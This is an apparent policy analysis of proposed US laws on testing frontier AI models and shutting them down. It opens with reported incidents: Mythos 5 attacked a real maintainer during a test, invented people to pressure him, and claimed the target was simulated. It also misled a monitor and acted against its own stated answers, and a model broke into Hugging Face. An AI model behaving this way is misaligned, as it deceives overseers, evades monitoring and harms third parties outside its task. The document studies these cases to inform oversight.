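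Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 justified attacks on real people by asserting that they were simulated.

Asking a model about its intentions does not solve this. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the software maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue its task with all 16 additions, it attacked every time. Even when also explicitly told not to attack, it did so in three of 25 trials. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. Lawmakers who question a model at a demonstration may therefore learn little about what it would do during a long task.

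One model passing a safety test is also weak evidence that another would pass. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the British test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

The same model can produce very different test results depending on its safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the systems around it during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The July test therefore overstated the danger from the product that customers use. A test of the finished product could understate the danger, because the developer might later loosen the safeguards, or users might get around them, as researchers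 did with Fable 5.

Adding a monitor doesn't guarantee that problems will be caught. Anthropic found that one of its new systems for reviewing models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

### Two bills and a request for hearings

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, about a month before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. On July 23, two days after the disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

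The second bill would require developers to build in ways to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use them, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The possible triggers include:

- a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown
- conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
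- a loss of human control

The bill would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million of computing power by companies earning at least $500 million a year from such technology, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Most violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on Lieu's website. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the department and preserve evidence, including the model's weights.

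A kill switch is useful only once someone knows it is needed. By the time OpenAI's alert went off on July 19, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. The switch would matter more if a model were still doing damage, though it would not stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Incident reports have the same weakness, since Anthropic could not have reported the January incident before discovering it in August. A reporting duty would work better alongside a duty to monitor tests. Even alone, it could prompt other developers to check their own records, as Anthropic did after reading about someone else's accident.

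Nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 to immediately schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. In their letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wanted the executives to answer questions under oath about what caused the incidents and whether the companies had been negligent, and wanted the public to hear from independent experts. As members of the minority party, they could not call the hearings themselves.

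LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, with answers due by October 1, ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for lawmakers in September. The expected speakers included Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the incident, so that members could hear from someone outside OpenAI.

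House Democrats were also preparing to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won control of the House in November.

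## Bills that would have the government test models itself

The incidents of summer 2026 strengthened calls for a law that developers could not opt out of. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups said the government should set binding safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. They also wanted models to be independently examined before deployment, "both internally and externally".

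Two House proposals would have federal employees test the models. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA test them shortly before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Both are stricter than S. 2938, under which a developer could ignore the Energy Department's findings. The idea of a federal reviewer predates the incidents. A 2024 Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created one in the Commerce Department.

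### Up to 60 days with the NSA

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026, and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. They would also have to explain how they had trained and tested the model and how they planned to deploy it.

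Without the rule on modifications, a developer could submit a model with strict safeguards, pass the review and loosen them a week later. But developers update their models often, and the Commerce Department would have to decide which changes are substantial. If it counted too many, the NSA would spend its time reviewing minor updates.

The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Because its expertise is in codes and computers, it is an excellent choice to test for the cyberattack abilities but a less obvious one for the weapons-related abilities. It would probably need help with those from the Energy Department's laboratories or from health agencies.

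This list also leaves out models disregarding the limits of their tasks, which caused most of the trouble in 2026. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test because it disregarded such limits. A review of how a model could help criminals might not reveal the harm it does without being asked.

The NSA would have "full access" to models, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. That could mean anything from asking a model unlimited questions to having a copy of its weights. The regulations would need to specify that access includes at least a version without safeguards.

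The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30. After that, one of two things would happen:

- If the NSA finished in time, the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.
- If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

The first rule would give the NSA much of the power of a licensing body. If the agency recommended a stronger filter, the developer would have to install one, and if it recommended changes that nobody knew how to make, the developer could not release the model. MeriTalk describes no procedure for appealing the agency's recommendations.

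The second rule protects developers from the open-ended delay that S. 2938 might allow, but a review finished after day 60 might not bind them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in a plan from OpenAI, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models but could not block them. It argues that such a requirement has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. An administration that disliked the American AI Security Act could weaken it by understaffing the NSA's review team.

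The developer could also cause the delay, for instance by sending its records late. Congress could prevent this by starting the 30 days only when the NSA has everything it needs. Congress could also delay the release of open-weight models until the NSA has finished its review, since the developer could not recall them if the NSA found a danger after release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic would provide desks, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment, New Jersey 101.5 reports. Because this access is voluntary, the companies can withdraw it.

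The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would make such access a legal requirement and give it to the government. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments before anyone introduces a bill, so the details could change considerably.

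According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before a company deployed them internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents and would face civil penalties for violations. States could pass stricter laws.

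*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies and points out that the Pentagon already stations staff from its Defense Contract Management Agency in weapons factories to watch the work. An examiner who is present during training can ask about a strange result the same day. The NSA's reviewers would see a model when it was almost finished. By then, changes are more expensive and the company has probably planned its launch.

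Testing models before internal deployment would also address some of the danger that testing only at release would miss. But it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was testing its research prototype at the time and a company could argue that a test is not a deployment. The final bill should specify whether evaluators must approve the conditions of dangerous tests as well as the use of finished models.

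The draft's main weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is its timetable. The commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. If he was right, AI could reach that point before the evaluators started work.

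Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards. But the evaluators could start before the standards are complete. CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, and a law could make those tests mandatory within a few months while the government finished hiring and writing the standards.

### Limits on growth and liability for accidents

Most testing bills deal with one model at a time. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require a company to set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to stay within those limits.

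A limit on inputs might cap the computing power a company uses for training. It would be fairly easy to check, but better algorithms could let the company make rapid progress within the limit, as Anthropic did in 2026 with models trained on fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A limit on capabilities would restrict progress directly. For example, a company might agree that no new model would score more than a certain amount above its predecessor on a set of hacking tasks. This requires a reliable measure, and companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on it.

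CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, perhaps faster than people can check the results. An evaluator could approve a model that then produces a much more capable successor before the next scheduled test.

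The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for instance, was not OpenAI's customer and had not agreed to anything. Under such a rule, the company could seek compensation without relying on OpenAI's goodwill, and OpenAI would have had a stronger financial reason to watch its tests.

Liability applies even if a model has passed every test, so it covers harms that testers miss. It is much less useful against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay. The word "unintended" will also cause disputes. If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital, for example, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not. If federal evaluators ran a test as carelessly as some testers did in July 2026, and the model escaped, it might be unfair to make the developer pay for all the damage.

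### One imagined model under each bill

Suppose the president signs both bills on July 1, 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect on January 1, 2029. Suppose also that an American company is then finishing a model that, without proper safeguards, could break into a power company's control systems. The table follows the model under each law separately. The length of the SAFE AI Act's tests is a guess, because published descriptions of the draft do not mention a time limit.

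| Date in 2029 | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | No government tester has the model | Evaluators at the company start testing it |
| February 1 | Employees start using the model | Employees wait for the evaluators |
| February 19 | Employees continue using it | Employees start using it, with restrictions on what it can reach |
| March 1 | The NSA gets access, and its 30 days begin | Evaluators start testing the version meant for the public |
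| March 31 | The NSA extends the review by 30 days | Evaluators report the danger to power companies, and the commerce secretary blocks the release |
| April 20 | The NSA finds the same danger and recommends a stronger filter | The company is retraining the model |
| April 30 | The company has installed the filter and releases the model | Evaluators test the retrained model |
| May 15 | The public is using the model | The secretary lifts the block, and the company releases the model |

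Under the American AI Security Act, employees could use the model for four weeks in February before the NSA saw it. If the model damaged another company's systems during that time, the review would come too late to prevent the damage. This gap is more informative than the final release dates, which depend on invented test results.

If the NSA is short of staff and has not finished by April 30, the company can release the model without the stronger filter, even though the NSA might have discovered the danger a week later.

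On July 10, the company wants to let the model operate customers' computers. If that counts as a substantial modification, the NSA gets another review, which could last until September 8. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would still be working at the company, so they could start testing the feature while the engineers were building it.

In October, a customer asks the model to collect some missing invoices, and the model breaks into a supplier's server to get them. The supplier could seek compensation from the developer under the SAFE AI Act, even though the evaluators had cleared the model.

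If the company had finished its model a year earlier, in early 2028, the SAFE AI Act would not have provided resident evaluators. The commerce secretary could have issued an emergency order, but would have had to learn of the danger from someone else.

### Senator Cantwell's division of labour

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a six-point framework on October 7, 2026, without legislative text. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and update those standards as the risks changed, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The government and third-party groups would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether companies complied.

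A Democratic committee aide said that measuring whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, for example, might require national security expertise. The aide said a private tester might be well suited to finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. Private evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR have studied deceptive behaviour for years, and most of that work, unlike judging a weapons design, involves no secrets. But a single incident can involve both kinds of risk. In the British test, Mythos 5 wrote malicious code and invented people to pressure someone into accepting it. If one group tested only its hacking and another only its honesty, both might miss how the two combined, so the groups would need to share results and run some tests together.

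Continuous testing also avoids the need to decide whether each update is a substantial modification. It costs more because testers must keep testing a model for as long as people use it.

The framework leaves open what would happen to a company that failed a test. The aide said that the senators would work out enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties, as they turned the framework into one or more bills. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get "heightened review", which could mean anything from an extra report to a ban.

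Cantwell's position has changed considerably since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored S. 3952, which provides only for voluntary testing standards. Her views matter more since the November elections because she may now return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The committee's current chairman, Ted Cruz, has said he wants "independent judges" of AI safety, so the two might agree on using some outside testers. They are further apart on state laws, which Cruz calls a "burgeoning patchwork".

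### Why the testers might need to be federal employees

Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right about the most secret subjects, such as nuclear weapon design.

The argument is weaker for other tests. Britain's AI Security Institute published detailed results about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and private companies built some of the simulated networks that developers used in 2026. The government can also give clearances to private contractors. Secret knowledge is therefore a good reason to have some cleared testers, but not to require that every tester work for the government.

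A broader argument for government testing is independence. Safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests by the developers or by vendors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). "Entirely" is an exaggeration, since CAISI and the British institute also test models, but both have depended on developers' cooperation to see models before release. A private tester that a company selects and pays may worry about losing the next contract, while a federal evaluator's salary doesn't depend on whether the model passes.

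Government testing could also be quicker to organise. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on licensed private testers, many of whom would first have to build up their staff and methods. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. This advantage would shrink if many more companies could build frontier models.

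### The objections to government testers

The government would have to compete with AI companies for people. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector and that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Testers who lack computers and colleagues as good as the developer's may have to accept the developer's explanation of what they see.

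Money would solve part of this problem. CAISI has an appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), though the Associated Press reported $10 million. The draft law that Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June would have authorised $100 million a year and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also recommends letting such a centre hire people directly, without the usual federal procedures.

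A rough calculation suggests the task is manageable. Suppose five developers each submit six new or modified models a year, and each review takes 30 days. The testers would have 30 reviews a year, with two or three under way at any time, or about five if each review took 60 days. Assigning 15 people to each of five simultaneous reviews would require 75 people. At $300,000 per person, including overheads, that would cost $22.5 million a year, more than CAISI's current appropriation but less than a quarter of the proposed one. Computing power would cost extra. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

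Secrecy is harder to avoid, especially at the NSA. If the NSA classified its results, outside scientists could not check them, and a company whose model failed might not learn exactly why. The NSA might also keep some of the flaws it found secret so that it could use them for spying. Congress could reduce both problems by leaving the final decision to a civilian agency, which could publish its reasons without the details that would help an attacker.

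Hatheway's worry about reviewers who are too close to the companies applies especially to resident evaluators. People who share an office with a company's engineers may come to trust them too much, or hope to work for the company later. The banking precedent is not entirely reassuring, because federal examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could move evaluators between companies every year or two and make them wait before accepting a job with a company they had examined. These rules would reduce the risk but make recruiting harder.

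Another danger is political control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said in October that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest provisions for a president who dislikes a company to abuse. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his comment, which was about the FRONTIER Act but applies equally to the SAFE AI Act. The sudden restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026 make this fear reasonable.

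Anthropic's own draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or damage above $1 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic would benefit from these limits, but requiring a judge's approval is still a good protection against a vendetta. Going to court takes time, which matters if a model is already attacking other systems. Congress could let the commerce secretary act at once and require a judge to confirm the order within a few days. Jacobs's office says the SAFE AI Act would include "due process" but does not explain what kind.

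Gottheimer tells those who fear delay that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The 60-day limit supports him, since a first release would have to wait longer only if the NSA's recommendations took time to carry out. Repeated reviews could still burden a company that makes frequent changes. Resident evaluators might delay releases less because they could start early, but they would delay internal use, which no current federal law restricts. Companies would object that this slows their research. The sponsors, who also want the power to limit how fast models improve, may accept that.

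### What Congress would receive

None of these proposals emphasizes reporting to Congress. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act does not mention any requirement to send lawmakers review results. But in November, Gottheimer stressed that intelligence leaders should keep sharing information and briefing Congress. The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, could ask for briefings on particular models, but most members of Congress would not attend them or see the classified results. GAO might not be able to get the results for them either, because its right to agency records has an exception for foreign intelligence.

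Congress would probably find it easier to get results under the SAFE AI Act, because the Commerce Department would hold the evaluations and GAO could normally request them. The sponsors promise more transparency from companies and mandatory incident reports, but their announcement does not mention regular reports to Congress. Cantwell's framework would have developers publicly disclose their models' risks and what they were doing about them, so members of Congress could read the developers' own accounts.

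S. 2938 would at least require an annual summary of the government's tests. The newer bills could improve on that by having evaluators send a classified report on each model to the relevant committees, and an unclassified summary to every member of Congress, before the developer releases the model. This would add little work, since the evaluators would already be writing up their findings for the agency that decides whether to block a release.

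## Bills that rely on licensed private testers

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would leave testing to private organisations and have the government decide which of them are good enough to do it. Each act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic's draft bill would also use private testers but would only require them to register.

The three proposals differ most in what happens after a tester finds something alarming. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to get approval before releasing the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge.

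### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These developers would have had to publish a plan for managing severe risks and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following it. The draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The auditing rules and the override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

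The override of state laws drew the most opposition. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan defended it only as part of a bill with the strongest possible federal rules. Without a meaningful federal standard, she said, overriding state laws amounts to "a moratorium". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

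As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the rules for frontier developers separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and had not become law by early December.

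The sponsors changed some important definitions between the June draft and the July bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the July bill requires a catastrophe to come from a "single incident", which the June draft did not. A model that helped criminals commit 100 separate thefts of $20 million each therefore might not count as a catastrophic risk, although the total loss would be $2 billion. The July bill also expanded the list of incidents that companies must report to include a model deceiving its own developer, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

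### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by size and gives the largest ones the most duties.

| Category | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
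| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organization |

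Like S. 2938, the threshold in the first line of the table would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would make this weakness harder to fix, because the Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

### What a verification organization would assess

A large developer's yearly auditor would check whether the company kept its own promises, so a company that promised very little could pass. An independent verification organization would judge whether the promises and the company's actual precautions were good enough. It would cover models used only by the company's staff as well as models for customers.

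The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control.

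This principle is sensible but very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 2%, the expected harm is $20 billion and the model passes, but at 4% the expected harm is $40 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such a chance accurately enough to tell 2% from 4%, so two honest organizations could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. The standard also allows a more useful product to be more dangerous, which the people exposed to the danger may not accept.

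A verification organization would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would have to report at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the organization would then have a week to say whether that was enough.

None of this has to happen before a release. If an organization reports on January 15 and the company finishes a new model in February, the company can publish its own risk assessment and release the model the same day. The next outside report might not arrive until July. Two safeguards could produce an earlier report, but both depend on someone noticing the danger early. The organization must report within seven days if it decides that a new model invalidates its earlier conclusions, and the Commerce Department can demand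 an extra assessment at any time.

The company could also reject the advice. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an organization, give it access or answer its reports, but lists no fine for refusing a recommended change. The department's regulations might make some changes compulsory.

The first required report might come more than two years after the bill became law. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the department would have until December 28 to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verification organization. If the department issued that licence in March 2028, the first report might not arrive until September 2029.

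### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could act much sooner, because the bill's emergency powers do not depend on the licensed testers. If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A verification organization that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting no more than 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could demand a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten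 years.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. No court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. Amuse on X objects that a small company might not survive that long, since investors and engineers leave a firm that cannot work. The objection is reasonable, but letting a court freeze every order immediately would make the power useless in a real emergency. Congress could reduce the damage by giving small companies a faster hearing.

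These rules would have improved the government's treatment of Fable 5 in June 2026. Unlike the directive that Anthropic received, an order under this bill would have to describe the danger, any possible correction, and what would end the restriction. The secretary would also have struggled to justify an order, because older models could do the same work as Fable 5.

The bill tries to stop officials from avoiding these requirements. It would make emergency orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still claim to be acting for a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

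The secretary could order a developer to stop distributing a model's weights, but the order would not bind people who had already downloaded them and were acting independently of the developer.

The secretary would also have had difficulty using this power after the Hugging Face break-in without showing that OpenAI's models might soon cause harm on a much larger scale. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

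Four congressional committees would receive each emergency order and the reasons for it within three days. In June 2026, members of Congress had to write to the commerce secretary to ask for such reasons. Congress would learn less about ordinary assessments, because developers would publish redacted copies and the department would send Congress only a yearly summary of serious incidents, with the companies' names removed. GAO could probably request the full assessments.

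### Trahan's revision

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, mainly in how it treated state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. This override was narrower than the one in the June draft. Trahan's office told Saxena that the June draft would override a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, but that law would probably have survived the July bill. However, the July bill had dropped the three-year limit, so its override would have been permanent.

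The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's December article on the bills. Democrats had just won full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues thought states might act faster than Congress. Because states could require more than the federal government did, developers would lose one of their main reasons to support the bill, the prospect of following one set of rules instead of several.

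Hashim, Irwin and Ford also report that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, but testers without a common standard could disagree about what counts as dangerous. The federal system might therefore be weak, so keeping the state laws is a sensible precaution.

### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

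Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants a stricter system. His MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argued in October that companies cannot police themselves because of "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem. Each company has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to slow down. This is a good argument for a rule that applies to every company, but not necessarily for one that requires approval, since compulsory testing would also put competitors on an equal footing. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the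 most promising ideas.

Requiring approval changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. The FRONTIER Act allows a model's public release unless the secretary can show an imminent catastrophic risk, while an approval system blocks release until someone is satisfied that the model is safe enough. If tests can't show whether a model would help a novice make a virus, the FRONTIER Act would probably allow the release and an approval system might not.

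The approval system would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also give officials more chances to delay harmless ones. To be fair, it should tell developers in advance what evidence they need, decide by a fixed date, and offer written reasons and a quick appeal if the answer is no. Without a deadline, an administration could block a company's product by failing to answer.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further still and license the companies themselves. Those worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's permission to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

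### Anthropic's draft

Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and have outside evaluators review them regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Private, with a federal licence | Private, with a federal licence | Private, registered with the Commerce Department |
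| Timing of outside assessment | At least every six months | Before release | Regularly |
| Who can stop a release | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | The government, by refusing approval | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas; kept in the revised version | Kept | Some overridden |

Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though both set the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. One difference is the list of dangers. The draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The FRONTIER Act would cover a model that could help someone make nerve gas, but Anthropic's draft apparently would not.

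The procedure also differs. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. This is a little unfair, because the judge would reach that stage only if the model already threatened a disaster. But a judge with no technical staff would have to decide between the department's experts and the developer's, who would usually know the model better.

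Hashim also objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules, which is a serious flaw in a law about a technology that changes every few months. But Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from test environments and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

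### Who chooses and pays the tester

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own licensed verification organization. There are only about five frontier developers, so an organization that lost one as a customer might lose most of its income.

The bill has some protections against lenient testing. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money came from. An organization could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give testers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many.

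Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill only partly provides that. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed organization unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would take on work that might lead to a billion-dollar lawsuit. But this protection is so broad that a careless tester would risk little beyond losing its licence.

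Competition can also make the problem worse. Hashim reports Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" because Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Requiring a licence makes this less likely, but evaluators would still have an incentive to do it.

A field experiment on pollution suggests a better arrangement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more accurately, and the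 factories they audited polluted less.

Smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so rechecking would work less well for AI. But Congress could easily copy the other two parts by having the Commerce Department collect a fee from each very large developer and assign the testers itself. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered a related idea in July, a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

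### Too few testers, and the advantage to large companies

The FRONTIER Act would give private testers some time to get started, because very large developers would not have to hire a verification organization until a year after the first one was licensed. But that first licence would start the one-year period for every developer. If the only licensed organization could handle just one client, the other developers would break the law through no fault of their own. Congress could fix this by starting each developer's period only when a licensed organization can take it on.

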